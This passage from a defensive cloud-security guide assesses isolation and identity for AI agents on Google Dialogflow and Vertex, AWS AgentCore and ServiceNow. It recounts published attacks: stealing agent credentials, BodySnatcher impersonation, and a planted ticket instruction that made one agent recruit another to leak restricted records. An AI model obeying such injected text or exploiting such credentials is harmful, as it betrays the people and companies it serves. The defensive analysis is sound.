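The web server's permission passes the test but is too broad. The server faces the public and has no reason to open conversations with the HR assistant. Google Cloud documents a condition that limits a service account to one agent, and the retailer should apply it here. The administrators' import right also passes only because the grant is so broad, so protection depends on reviewing the file.

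### Checking the answers in a disposable project

The documentation will fill in only some cells of the table. To test the rest, the architect can create a project with no connection to production and put two simple agents in it with invented data. The architect can then create two test accounts, one that may edit only agent A and one that may edit only agent B. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends testing agents in a sandbox before production.

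The assessment starts with the provider's rules on security testing, which set what a customer may do and differ between providers. A managed runtime remains the provider's machine even when it serves only the customer's test project. The checks below use only ordinary features and do not involve reading credentials, altering system files or trying to reach another customer.

| Check | What the tester does | Result that shows a gap |
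|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Stores a random word through agent A's code, then looks for it from agent B | Agent B finds the word |
| Revert | Restores agent A's earlier version and opens a new conversation | The word, or the changed behaviour, is still there |
| Borrowed identity | As agent A's editor, adds a tool that calls a test function which that editor may not call | The call succeeds |
| Import | As agent A's editor, imports a file with one harmless setting that the editor may not change by hand | The platform accepts the setting |
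| Outbound access | Sends the random word from agent A's code to an address the tester owns, with the perimeter on | The word arrives |
| Withdrawn rights | Removes the editor's role while the editor's console is open | The editor can still save changes |
| Log | Reads the audit log after each check above | The log lacks the change, or the settings before and after it |

If agent B finds the word, this proves that the two agents share something, regardless of the documentation. If it doesn't, they may still share an environment, because providers run several copies of the same environment and the two agents may have landed on different ones. Suppose the platform spreads conversations evenly over *k* copies and the word is on one of them. Each check misses it with probability 1 − 1/*k*, so *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − 1/*k*)^*n*. With 10 copies, 20 checks would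 miss a shared environment about 12% of the time, and 50 checks about 0.5% of the time. Real platforms spread traffic less evenly, so these figures are a rough guide to how many times to repeat the check.

The tester should also look for the word from agent A itself. If the word is still present in A's later conversations but never appears in B's, that is fair evidence that the agents are separated. If it is missing from A's later conversations too, the environment may simply discard what code writes. That would make an attacker's changes less likely to persist, but it would not show whether the agents are separated.

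The log check often takes the most patience, since entries can arrive late and the useful detail may be in a separate log that the customer has to turn on. It also helps to check who can write to the log. Shparaga and Hasson list permission to create log entries among the Agent Engine identity's defaults. On a platform with that default, an entry that appears to come from the agent could come from an attacker's code.

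If a check turns up something unexpected on the provider's side, the tester should stop and report it. If the rules do not permit a check, the architect can ask the provider in writing and assume the effect is possible until a satisfactory answer arrives. Keeping the test project as a script makes it practical to rerun the checks when the provider adds a feature.

### What documents, contracts and answers can establish

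Provider documentation is good evidence of *G(p)* but much poorer evidence of *E(p)*. For example, Google Cloud writes that an account with the condition limiting it to one agent can call the Dialogflow interface for that agent "but not other agents in the project". This describes which requests Google will accept. An administrator could easily think it also describes which agents the account can affect, and that reading was wrong until the code block fix.

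Documentation can also be wrong about effects it does describe. According to Google Cloud's *Using VPC Service Controls*, agent data and conversation requests and responses "cannot leave your service perimeter" when a customer protects Dialogflow with a perimeter. But Varonis sent data out from an agent inside one. The same documentation lists exceptions, such as integrations that let third-party applications connect to an agent whether or not the agent is inside the perimeter. An architect should copy such exceptions into the table, because a provider has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product, but should test absolute promises.

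The UK government's guidance *Implementing the Cloud Security Principles* distinguishes several kinds of support for a provider's claims. When a provider only asserts a claim, customers depend on its honesty, accuracy and completeness. How far to trust the provider then depends on factors such as the maturity of its security work and its record of dealing with past problems. Google's record counts somewhat in its favor because it fixed the Dialogflow flaws that researchers reported, though the code block fix took about seven months from the report.

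A contract adds a promise that the customer can enforce, provided the promise is specific. *Implementing the Cloud Security Principles* warns that generic clauses add cost, have limited value and may be unenforceable. "The provider will maintain appropriate isolation" is one such clause. A better clause for the retailer would require the provider to tell it, within 30 days of a fix, about any flaw that let an editor of one agent affect another agent. This would not prevent flaws, but it would give the retailer a date from which to search its records. A small customer may not be able to negotiate any such term with a large cloud company, in which case a written answer from the provider's security team is probably the best it can get.

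According to the same guidance, an independent reviewer may not work to a recognised standard or may not assess a principle thoroughly, so customers should check that the testing and the reviewer's skills are adequate. For the retailer, this means asking whether the reviewer tested separation between two agents in one project, because even an excellent review of the separation between Google's customers might not cover that.

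Questions to a provider work best when a yes or no would settle a cell of the table. One example is "Can code from two agents in the same project run in the same container?" A broad question like "Is the platform secure?" tends to get marketing material in reply. The architect can record each answer with the date and the name of the person who gave it.

### How providers respond when someone finds a gap

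A provider's past responses show an architect what kind of notice to expect. Google has used four kinds for its agent products since 2025.

| Response | Example | What happened to the gap | What is left for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent server-side fix | Code block environment, April and June 2026 | Google closed it | Look back through past changes |
| Fix with a published CVE | Playbook import, March 2026 | Google closed it | Check who held the permission before the fix |
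| Changed documentation | Agent Engine, after the Palo Alto Networks findings | The customer has to close it | Read the new text and choose a narrower identity |
| "Working as intended" | Agent Engine, January 2026 | It stays | Restrict the permission and replace the default identity |

A server-side fix protects every customer at once, but customers do not learn that they were exposed. A provider has good reason to keep quiet until the fix is complete. Google Cloud's *Dialogflow release notes* had no entry for either code block fix by early September 2026, two months after Varonis published. A customer who relied on those notes would not have known to audit its playbooks.

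Customers often get a CVE record late. Google announced the import flaw 53 days after patching it, and the CVE followed 35 days later. The CVE for the earlier webhook flaw came about ten months after the fix. NIST tags the import flaw "Exclusively Hosted Service", which means customers don't need to act, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. Security teams often discard entries with nothing to patch, but doing so here would exclude the flaws that matter most to an assessment of the platform.

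SecurityWeek also reports that Google plans to publish advisories for such critical flaws among its security bulletins. Google rated the import flaw critical, yet Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* published between 20 February and 7 August 2026 include no Dialogflow entry. Other notices appear only in the release notes. In December 2025, Google Cloud used them to disclose an authentication bypass in Dialogflow CX Messenger, its website chat window, which affected certain agents that relied on an outside identity service. Versions released after 20 August had the fix, and the note gives no CVE number. An architect has to follow the release notes, the bulletins and the CVE catalogue, as well as the researchers' own publications for cases like the code blocks.

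When a provider changes its documentation, *E(p)* stays the same, but customers have a better chance of working it out. AWS did this when it reworded its description of a sandbox for agents' code. Rewording is a reasonable response if the original text was misleading and customers have a setting that closes the gap. It doesn't help customers who finished an assessment before the change, so the architect should save a dated copy of any passage used to make a decision.

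When a vendor classifies a behavior as "working as intended," it may not publish a security bulletin about it. As of September 2026, the Google Cloud *Security bulletins* for Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the product family formerly called Vertex AI, listed two flaws for the year. Neither concerns the identity that Agent Engine gives to uploaded code. A company that checks only the bulletins would therefore conclude that this identity needed no review.

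### Whether "working as intended" is a fair answer

A solid argument supports Google's position on Agent Engine. A program that reads a database needs credentials for it, and whoever writes the program decides what it does with them. The same is true of virtual machines and most services that host code. The provider can't reliably tell a legitimate query from a theft by the same account. Engineers who deploy software usually know this, and customers can give the program an identity with fewer permissions if the default worries them.

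Shparaga and Hasson answer that the person gained rights they did not need to make the update, and that this is privilege escalation. They base this on how customers grant permissions. An administrator sees a name such as `aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update`, reads a line of description and concludes that its holder can update an agent. The administrator could not tell from the name that the permission also opens access to every chat session in the project. By default the identity can also update those sessions and has full rights over the agents' stored memories, so the holder could both read and alter what an agent remembers.

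Google does treat some ways of borrowing an identity as flaws. Google Cloud rated CVE-2026-4644 as high severity because it let a user of Integration Connectors, its service for linking business systems, attach a service account without authorization and take over a project. In June and July 2026, Google Cloud also announced fixes to two developer services, Cloud Build and Developer Connect. For certain connections to outside code repositories, both had checked only whether the service agent had permission to fetch a stored secret. They now also check the caller's permission.

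A user seems to need permission for an identity when attaching or using it, but not when changing the code of a program that already has it. Engineers will recognise this distinction, but whoever obtains the credentials gains the same access either way. The distinction is most defensible for Agent Engine, because customers buy that service to run their own code. It is much harder to defend for the read-only role on Ray, because a reasonable administrator would not expect a viewer to gain full control of a machine.

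The retailer can act without settling whether this is a flaw or a feature. If it moved the refund assistant to Agent Engine with the default identity, the three developers could use their update permission to reach every chat session in the project, and the row in its table would show a gap whatever Google called it. Given Google's answer, the retailer will have to close that gap itself.

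## Whose authority the agent uses: service identities and callers

To close that gap, the retailer must decide which account each agent uses. It must also decide whom each agent acts for, because the refund assistant should show each shopper only her own orders. Google Cloud distinguishes the user's identity, the agent's identity, and a delegated identity that combines the two when the agent acts for a particular person.

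Teams sometimes set the account an agent runs under by accident and never consider the user's permissions. In *PERMISSION_DENIED*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone who had deployed an agent could not tell which account it was running under. Another participant suggested granting the missing permission to the default service agent. That may well have cleared the error, but it would also have given the permission to every agent in the project that used the default.

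### One refund under three arrangements

To pay £35 for the broken kettle, the refund assistant has to look up the shopper's order and call the refund function.

Under a shared default identity, both requests come from the project's service agent, so the refund function cannot distinguish them from a request by the FAQ bot. The request also doesn't prove which shopper is asking for the refund, so the function has to rely on whatever order number the model supplied.

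With a dedicated identity, the retailer gives the refund assistant its own account, and the refund function rejects every other caller. This prevents a hijacked FAQ bot from paying refunds, but not a hijacked refund assistant, which can also look up any customer's order because its account has to work for all shoppers.

Delegated access adds the shopper's own authority. When she logs in, the assistant exchanges proof of her login for a short-lived token that identifies them both and works only for the order and refund services. The order system then returns only her orders. The refund function checks that the kettle is on one of them and pays from its own account. Shoppers may request refunds but not issue them, so the refund function holds the permission to pay and the assistant does not.

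| Arrangement | What the request proves | Reach of a hijacked refund assistant | Reach of a hijacked FAQ bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared default identity | Some agent in the project sent it | All orders and refunds, and anything else the shared account can open | The same |
| Dedicated identity | The refund assistant sent it | All orders and refunds | Product search |
| Dedicated identity with delegated access | The refund assistant sent it for this shopper | Orders and refunds of shoppers who use it during the hijack | Product search |

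When agents share an identity, the least protected one determines the risk for all of them. Suppose the FAQ bot has a 10% chance of being hijacked within a year and the other two agents have a 2% chance each, independently of one another. With a shared account, an attacker can reach the refund function by hijacking any of the three, and the chance of this is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 14%. With dedicated accounts, it is 2%. These percentages are invented, but the effect is the same whenever one agent is much easier to hijack than the rest.

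Let *A* be the set of actions the agent's account may take and *U* the set of actions the user may take. An agent that relies on its own account can take any action in *A* for anyone who persuades it. With delegated access, it can take only the actions in both sets, *U* ∩ *A*.

Delegation doesn't stop a shopper from lying about the state of her kettle. It also depends on a login, which a shopper who checked out as a guest doesn't have. Before issuing a guest a token, the retailer would need some other proof of identity, such as a code sent to the email address on the order.

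### The default identity on Vertex AI

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, measured what the shared default identity in Agent Engine could access. Its study, *Double Agents*, is separate from XM Cyber's similarly titled study of the same identity. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool designed to reveal the runtime's credentials, then tried those credentials outside the agent.

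The credentials could read everything in every storage bucket in the customer's project. If the retailer kept a payroll export in one of those buckets, the FAQ bot's account could open it.

Unit 42 also used the same credentials to download private container images from Google, packaged copies of the software that runs Agent Engine, and could list other private images it had not known about. An ordinary customer account could not open those repositories. The researchers also found build files that named a restricted Google storage bucket, but the credentials did not open it. Google told them that separate controls prevent the service agent from altering production images. An attacker could therefore have studied Google's software for weaknesses but, according to Google, could not have tampered with what other customers run.

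A third finding concerns OAuth scopes, which limit the Google services where an access token can be used. The default scopes included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not edit them. A scope alone does not give access to data, because the account also needs permission. Google did not grant permissions for those services by default, so Unit 42 read no email. The risk is that an administrator later grants such a permission for another purpose, and the scopes would not block the access.

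The researchers had permission to deploy an agent, which an outsider would not have. Unit 42 suggests that an attacker could instead publish a useful-looking agent and wait for companies to deploy it, so the retailer should review ready-made agents as it would any other outside code. Unit 42 works for a company that sells agent security products, but its finding on storage matches what Shparaga and Hasson reported two months earlier.

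Google has clarified its documentation and changed the deployment process, and the second change means the researchers' code may no longer work as published. Neither change reduces the default account's permissions, and Google advises customers to use their own service account instead. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes a field, `effectiveIdentity`, that shows which account each deployed agent uses. Architects can check it to find agents that still use the default account.

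### Roles that a setup tool creates

A separate identity for each agent gives no protection if every identity has rights over all the agents. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, Unit 42 found this problem on AgentCore in a study published on 8 April 2026. AWS's starter toolkit deploys agents from the command line and, by default, creates an execution role for each one. Unit 42 found that these roles used wildcards, which match every resource of a given kind in the AWS account.

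| Right in the automatic role | Effect if an attacker controls one agent |
|---|---|
| Read and write any agent's memory | The attacker can read other agents' conversations or plant false ones |
| Download any container image | The attacker can read the code of other agents and of unrelated programs |
| Use any code interpreter | The attacker can run code under that interpreter's role, which may have wider rights |
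| Call any agent | The attacker can pass requests to an agent with more powerful tools |

The first two rights are also more dangerous together. To open another agent's memory, an attacker needs the memory's identifier, which is hard to guess and so worked as a kind of password. Unit 42 found it stored without the protection a password would need, in a file inside the target agent's container image, which the role allowed an attacker to download.

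Unit 42 reported the roles to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS responded that the roles have a "flat permission structure" and "should never be used in a production system", and it added a warning to its documentation. This is a fair description of a quick-start tool, but a working prototype tends to go live with whatever role it has, particularly when the person who built it never saw the role being created.

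The customer has to replace these automatic roles, because AWS treats them as a development convenience and has announced no fix. Administrators can find them by the prefix `AmazonBedrockAgentCoreSDKRuntime`, which is listed in AWS's *Runtime Permissions*. The policy printed on that page lacks the rights over memory, code interpreters and other agents that Unit 42 found, so either AWS has narrowed the roles or the page is incomplete. An administrator should therefore read the policy attached to each role. The page also directs new projects to a different tool, the AgentCore CLI, but this doesn't change the roles of agents already deployed.

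Developers who use the toolkit need permission to create roles whose names contain "AgentCore" and to attach policies to them. Anyone who can deploy an agent this way can therefore also give its role more permissions. For production, an administrator can create the role in advance and withhold that permission from developers.

The sample role in AWS's current documentation also needs trimming, because it still allows an agent to download every container image in the account within one region. AWS does include a useful restriction that lets AgentCore assume the role only for resources in the customer's own account. Without this condition, another AWS customer might be able to get the service to use the retailer's role, making AgentCore itself a confused deputy.

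### Giving each agent its own account

On Dialogflow CX, the retailer needs an account for the FAQ bot in addition to the ones already proposed for the refund assistant and the staff record lookup. The FAQ bot's account should only be able to search product pages, and none of the three accounts should be able to list storage buckets.

Google offers a stronger form of this on Agent Runtime, its current name for Agent Engine. A developer can request an Agent Identity when creating an agent. This identity belongs to that agent alone, other accounts cannot impersonate it, and nobody can create a long-lasting key for it. The agent can initially access the models and its own sessions, memories and logs. Google also binds each access token to a certificate held by the agent, so a stolen token fails when used from another machine. Attackers who run code inside the agent can presumably still use the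 token there, so the account's rights still matter.

Agent Identity is optional, and Google lists support for it in Agent Runtime, Gemini Enterprise and Cloud Run. Dialogflow CX is not on the list, so the retailer's current agents would keep using ordinary service accounts.

An administrator can undo the separation with one grant, because Google Cloud allows a role to be granted to every agent in a project or organization. Google Cloud suggests using these broad grants for common needs such as logging, and granting data access only to individual agents. However, its project-wide example includes a role that covers sessions and memory. Before copying that example, an architect should test whether it lets one agent read another's conversations.

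Separate accounts also need upkeep. When the retailer deletes an agent, the grants to its identity remain until someone removes them. A replacement receives a new identity even if its name and code are the same, so it starts without the old agent's rights. An administrator in a hurry may then grant it too much access, and a saved script with the correct grants would make that less likely. Google's principal access boundary policy can also restrict an agent to listed resources, regardless of later grants.

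AWS also advises that an agent's execution role should have no more rights than the accounts that can call the agent. This works well for the FAQ bot. Applying the rule literally to the refund assistant would be unwise, because its caller is the retailer's public web server, and giving that server refund rights would increase the risk. The retailer can satisfy the rule by giving the right to pay refunds to the refund function, and not to the web server or the assistant.

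### Acting with the user's own rights

A dedicated account for the HR assistant can still read every employee's salary, because any employee may ask about their own. A common remedy is an instruction or a line of code that filters the results for the person asking. An attacker who gets past the filter can read every record.

AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* demonstrates an alternative with an agent shared by sales and finance staff. For records in a database, it works like this:

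1. An employee signs in, and the company's login service issues a signed token that states the employee's department.
2. AgentCore checks the token, including the department, before any of the agent's code runs.
3. The agent passes a signed token to AWS's credential service, which returns credentials that last 15 minutes and carry the department as a label.
4. The database's access policy compares the label with the records requested and refuses anything from another department.

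The agent's own role has no access to the database and may only request these credentials. If a planted instruction causes the model to request finance records during a salesperson's conversation, the database access policy blocks the request. The retailer could label credentials with an employee number instead of a department, so that during an employee's conversation the agent can open only that employee's record.

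The same AWS example is weaker on document search. The agent's code adds the department filter to each query, and AWS acknowledges that its access policies cannot enforce that filter, so a hijacked agent could leave it out. AWS suggests a separate document collection for each department where isolation has to be strict. The HR assistant searches company policies, which all staff may read, so the retailer should keep the uploaded sick notes out of that collection.

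Outside services need another method, because they don't recognise AWS credentials. AWS compares three:

| Method | Whose rights apply | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The agent signs in as itself | The agent's, usually broad | The agent has to filter the results |
| The user consents in a browser | The user's | The user has to be present to approve |
| The agent exchanges the user's login for a new token | The user's | The outside service has to support the exchange |

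AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (30 April 2026) announced that AgentCore can exchange a user's token for a narrower one that targets a single service and carries the identities of both the user and the agent. The user does not have to consent again for each service.

Passing on the user's original token would be simpler, but it would make every tool that receives the token a potential confused deputy, according to *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE. If the HR assistant sent an employee's full token to the leave-booking service, a flaw there could expose anything else the token gives access to. The log would show the same account for every booking if the assistant called the service only as itself.

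In AWS's worked example with Salesforce, the exchange includes no separate token for the agent, so an architect who expects Salesforce's log to name both the employee and the agent should check this in a trial. Google Cloud states that its platform's logs show both identities when an agent acts for a user.

Google's documentation describes user-delegated access for outside tools such as Jira and GitHub, but an agent that calls Google Cloud services uses its own identity. If the retailer keeps order records in Google's storage, the assistant should therefore reach them through an order service that checks the shopper's token. The assistant's own account should have no direct access to the storage.

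Short-lived tokens reduce but don't eliminate the damage from a hijack. If the refund assistant's 2,000 daily conversations were spread evenly and each produced one 15-minute token, about 21 tokens would be valid at any moment. An attacker running code in a shared runtime could use those and collect new ones as shoppers arrived. Over a day, the attacker could reach the orders of up to 2,000 people, a serious breach but probably a far smaller one than losing the whole customer database.

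### BodySnatcher: a false caller

Delegated access depends on knowing who the user is. In 2025, ServiceNow, whose software many companies use for IT and HR requests, failed to verify users' identities properly, which let a stranger act as an administrator. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security tools for business software, found the flaw and named it BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, can receive messages from outside programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. For each connection, ServiceNow has to identify both the program and the employee using it. It identifies the program by a secret and matches the employee to a ServiceNow account through a feature called account linking.

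According to AppOmni, ServiceNow added connections for AI agents that used the same fixed secret on every customer's installation. Anyone who learned the secret from one installation could contact Virtual Agent at any company where those connections were active. Costello told TechInformed that this shared secret was the entry point. The connections then linked a caller to an employee's account by email address, without requiring a password or a second factor such as a code from a phone, so the company's own login protections never applied.

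AppOmni rates the combined risk of these two faults in an ordinary chatbot as relatively minimal, because an attacker could send support staff a message in an employee's name but could not see the reply. The damage came from an example agent that ServiceNow installed with its Now Assist AI Agents application. This agent could create records in any table, including those that hold user accounts and their roles. It could run even if the customer had not connected it to a chat channel, as long as it was active and the impersonated user had permission to use it.

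In AppOmni's demonstration, someone with no ServiceNow account impersonated an administrator and used the agent to create a new administrator account. The agent's tool required confirmation before each change, but it accepted that confirmation from the user in the conversation, who was the attacker.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by changing the secret and removing the example agent. Customers on ServiceNow's own cloud did not have to act. Self-hosted customers need at least version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents and 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official catalogue entry, gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and includes a January 2026 assessment in which CISA recorded no exploitation. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow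 Apps* also reports no known attacks.

AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. That ranking is hard to check, and AppOmni has a commercial interest in it because it sells a product for the problem. ServiceNow writes with more restraint in the catalogue that an attacker could do whatever the impersonated user was entitled to do. The two accounts agree in substance, because an attacker impersonating an administrator could create other administrators.

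### Rules for callers and channels

Suppose the retailer wants to offer its HR assistant through the staff chat application as well as the intranet. Each fault in BodySnatcher suggests a rule for connecting the assistant to the chat application.

| Fault at ServiceNow | Rule | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed secret for all customers | Give each integration its own secret and change it regularly | The chat application and the intranet have different secrets, so the retailer can cancel one without stopping the other |
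| An email address was enough to link an account | Require strong authentication when linking | An employee signs in and approves the link on a registered phone |
| A powerful example agent was active by default | Remove agents that nobody uses | Someone deletes the prebuilt shopping assistant left over from a trial |
| The agent's tool could write to any table | Recheck authorization at the tool | The staff record service checks the employee and the assistant on every request |

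A unique secret only protects against attackers who haven't stolen it, so account linking should also require strong authentication. AppOmni believes this would have stopped BodySnatcher at the impersonation stage. On ServiceNow, this requires both changing the account-linking setting and making sure the script that performs the link runs the check. The retailer can test this by trying to link a test employee's account without the phone.

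The rule on unused agents has to cover every active agent, including those with no channel. ServiceNow's management console flags agents idle for more than 90 days. New agents also need a review before release, because a customer can easily build one as powerful as the example agent ServiceNow removed.

When the tool rechecks authorization, it has to apply the agent's own limit, *A*, as well as the user's permissions, *U*. Checking only the user would not have stopped BodySnatcher, because the impersonated user really was an administrator and *U* contained almost everything. If the example agent had been able to write only to support tickets, *U* ∩ *A* would have contained only support tickets, even for an administrator. The system could also require a fresh login outside the chat to create an administrator account, since this is rarely done.

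AgentCore allows a similar mistake when it accepts a plain user ID in place of a signed token. Its broad managed policy, BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess, includes permission to obtain tokens this way. AWS advises production customers that have signed login tokens to deny this permission explicitly, but the sample execution role in the same documentation grants it for the agent's own workload identity. A developer who copies the sample without reading the advice could leave the HR assistant able to request a token in any employee's name.

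The retailer should deny that right in the role. If an agent does not need to receive user IDs from the program that calls it, AWS also recommends denying the separate permission to pass them. If it does need them, the log should record which cloud account supplied each user ID, so that an investigator can spot one server supplying the IDs of hundreds of employees.

Agents also sign in to outside services, and attackers want to steal the tokens for those connections. AWS keeps these tokens in a vault that releases them only to an authorized agent that proves its identity. The vault checks every request separately, even those from already trusted callers.

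### Agents that call other agents

Even when a platform identifies the user correctly, agents working together can leave a security hole. AppOmni showed this in an earlier study of ServiceNow, reported in November by The Hacker News (2025). Now Assist agents can find one another and split a task. ServiceNow enabled this by default. Its standard models supported the feature, agents on the same channel joined the same team automatically, and publishing an agent made it discoverable.

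Costello created a user who could open support tickets but not read other people's, and planted an instruction in one of that user's tickets. When an administrator asked a harmless agent to categorize the ticket, the agent followed the instruction and recruited a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the text of a restricted ticket into the low-privilege user's ticket, where that user could read it. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, agents gave a malicious user the administrator role and sent data out by email.

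The agents in this attack ran with the rights of the person who had started the conversation, which is normally what an architect wants from delegated access. That person was an administrator, so text written by a low-ranking user took effect with an administrator's authority, without any impersonation. Delegation protects data well when the attacker is the user in the conversation. But when the attacker has written something the agent reads, the limit is the rights of whichever user is in the conversation, so an agent that serves administrators needs a small *A*.

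ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation, so customers have to change the settings themselves. AppOmni recommends placing agents in separate teams by task, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot recruit one that edits records. It also recommends requiring a person to supervise powerful tools. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, lists separate ServiceNow settings for who can discover or invoke an agent and for what data the agent can reach. An administrator should review both, because a short list of permitted callers gives little protection if one of them is an agent that reads tickets from the public.

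The retailer would face the same decision if it let the FAQ bot pass refund requests to the refund assistant. The refund assistant should accept calls only from a short list of agents, and the FAQ bot should prove its identity with its own credentials. Google's Agent Identity supports this kind of sign-in between agents. The request must also carry the shopper's identity in a signed token that the refund assistant can check. If the FAQ bot only writes that the shopper is verified, anyone who can influence its text can make the same claim, and the refund assistant would be relying on evidence no better than the email address in BodySnatcher.

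## Isolating agents, sessions and code

Identity controls depend on isolation, the barriers that stop one program from reading or changing another's files, memory and credentials. For example, a signed token lets the refund assistant check who sent a request, but the check is worth little if the FAQ bot's code runs on the same machine and can read the refund assistant's credentials.

The retailer needs four kinds of isolation. The FAQ bot must not be able to access the refund assistant or the HR assistant. One shopper's conversation, and anything the agent remembers from it, must not carry over into another shopper's. Code that a model writes during a conversation, such as a script that totals a refund, should run where it cannot access the credentials for order records. Experiments on a test copy of an agent should not affect the production copy or access real customers' data.

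Christodorescu and colleagues describe a growing line of work that treats the model as an untrusted component and relies partly on isolation to contain it. For the retailer, this means assuming that a model will at some point do what an attacker wants, and deciding beforehand what the model will be able to reach.

### Process, container, microVM, project

A process is a running program with its own memory. A container adds a private view of the file system and of other processes, but all containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A microVM has its own kernel. The AWS equivalent of a project is an account.

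| Boundary | What it stops | What it leaves shared | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | One program overwriting another's memory | Files, network, often the user account and its credentials | Almost nothing |
| Container | A program seeing files and processes outside its package | The kernel, so one kernel flaw can expose every container | An image to build and patch |
| MicroVM | Code reaching the memory, files or kernel of another session | The physical machine, the agent's role, any attached storage | Start-up time, and memory for every session |
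| Separate project or account | Permissions granted in one from applying in another | Administrators, deployment pipelines, deliberate grants between projects | Duplicate roles, budgets, logs and scripts |

Projects belong at the strong end of the scale. They limit what someone can do with a credential, whereas microVMs limit what code can access. The retailer needs both, because stolen credentials often work from other machines, where the microVM can't restrict their use.

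AWS does not count processes or containers as security boundaries between agents that share a machine. On Runtime Instances, the AgentCore option that uses machines in the customer's own account, several agents can run on one machine. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, any code on such a machine can read every agent's credentials, so all the agents there must trust one another. If the retailer put the FAQ bot and the refund assistant on one instance, it would lose the benefit of giving them separate accounts.

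MicroVMs isolate agents more strongly than a shared instance does, and they would probably also be cheaper for the retailer's chat agents. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) reports a cost analysis by the firm eCorpIT, which names putting several agents on one host as a main way to control the cost of instances. In that analysis, microVMs tend to be cheaper below a break-even point of about 24% sustained processor use. A chat agent probably falls below that point because it spends most of its time waiting for the shopper or the model. Instances suit jobs that run for more than eight hours or need graphics processors, and none of the retailer's agents does either.

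MicroVMs still use resources while they sit idle. Suppose the refund assistant ran on AgentCore, and each of its 2,000 daily conversations lasted 5 minutes, after which its microVM stayed idle for the default 15. On average, about 28 microVMs (2,000 × 20 / 1,440) would be running at once. Reducing the idle limit to 5 minutes would halve that number and keep shoppers' data in memory for less time. But a shopper who came back after ten minutes would have to wait for a new microVM, and the agent would have to reload her conversation from storage.

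### What outlives a session

When a session's microVM stops, AWS destroys it and clears its memory, but the session continues. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, a session ID stays valid until the customer deletes the agent's runtime, and the next request that uses the ID starts a new microVM. If the customer has turned on session storage, the new microVM also has the session's old files, which are kept for 14 days according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Anyone who presents the right ID could therefore retrieve a photo from a week earlier.

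AgentCore checks only that the session ID has the right format. AWS's sample code either builds the ID from a user number and a conversation number or uses a random value. The retailer should use the random value because an attacker could guess the other, but the main control is still the back end's record of which shopper owns which session. For sensitive deployments, AWS recommends that each user, or each group of users, call the agent through a separate cloud identity. A separate identity for every shopper would be impractical, but the retailer can easily set up one for the public website and another for the staff intranet, which would keep the website out of HR sessions.

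Data can also leak between sessions through the agent's execution role. All of an agent's sessions normally use the same role, so code in one shopper's microVM could request another shopper's files from the storage service without crossing the microVM boundary. In October 2026, AWS added session context keys, which let a single policy restrict each session to its own data. The keys work only on version 2 of the runtime platform, so an architect has to check which version each agent uses.

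Attached storage needs a similar decision. Since November 2026, version 2 agents can use a customer's storage bucket as if it were a local folder. Customers can give each session its own folder or have all sessions share one. The refund assistant could keep shoppers' photos in session folders and returns policies in a shared one. Its role should have read-only access to the shared folder. Otherwise, an attacker in one conversation could rewrite the policy that the assistant reads in the next. Marking the files read-only from inside the microVM may not protect them, because AWS says its persistent file systems store such permissions without enforcing them.

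Long-term memory has the same weakness. If an attacker gets the agent to remember a false statement, for instance that a customer has already returned her kettle, that memory remains after the conversation's microVM is gone. The retailer should give each agent its own memory store and file every record under a customer number that the back end has verified. AWS also lets the retailer attach a policy to the store that lists who may use it. An explicit deny in that policy would block access even for an overly broad role such as those Unit 42 found in the starter toolkit.

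### Credentials inside the microVM

A microVM protects other sessions from the code running inside it, but it does not protect anything else in the same microVM from that code. This includes the execution role's credentials, which AgentCore makes available there because the agent needs them to work. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* states that the metadata service supplies these credentials whichever network mode the customer selects, so cutting off internet access does not remove them.

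*AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, a 2026 analysis by BeyondTrust, which sells access-control software, covers four kinds of AgentCore resource: the runtime that hosts a customer's agent, the managed harness, the code interpreter and a managed browser. Each runs in its own microVM. It reports that in all four, a person allowed to run commands or code there, or to direct the browser, could obtain the credentials of the resource's role.

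The shortest route to an agent's role credentials uses a feature that AWS introduced in March 2026. Developers can run commands directly in an agent's session, which is useful for tests and software builds that need no model. These commands run as root, the user with full control of the operating system, and go straight to the microVM, bypassing the model and any guardrails. BeyondTrust needed only one permission, `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand`, to obtain the role credentials of an existing agent. This worked only on agents whose callers authenticate with AWS's own permission system. Agents that require a signed login token rejected the call.

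If the retailer ran its agents on AgentCore in one AWS account, an administrator might give a marketing developer the managed policy BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess so that she could maintain the FAQ bot. That policy includes the command permission for every agent. She would have no right to open order records, but she could run a command in the refund assistant's microVM and then act as that assistant. With the ID of a live session, she could also read the files of the shopper in that conversation, because a command runs in the same container as the agent. The permission fails the containment test badly because *G(p)* holds the agents' runtimes, while *E(p)* holds everything their roles can open.

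Another route requires more permissions but can give an attacker more access. Someone who can create AgentCore resources and assign roles to them can create a resource with any role that AgentCore may use in the account, including the most powerful, and then take that role's credentials.

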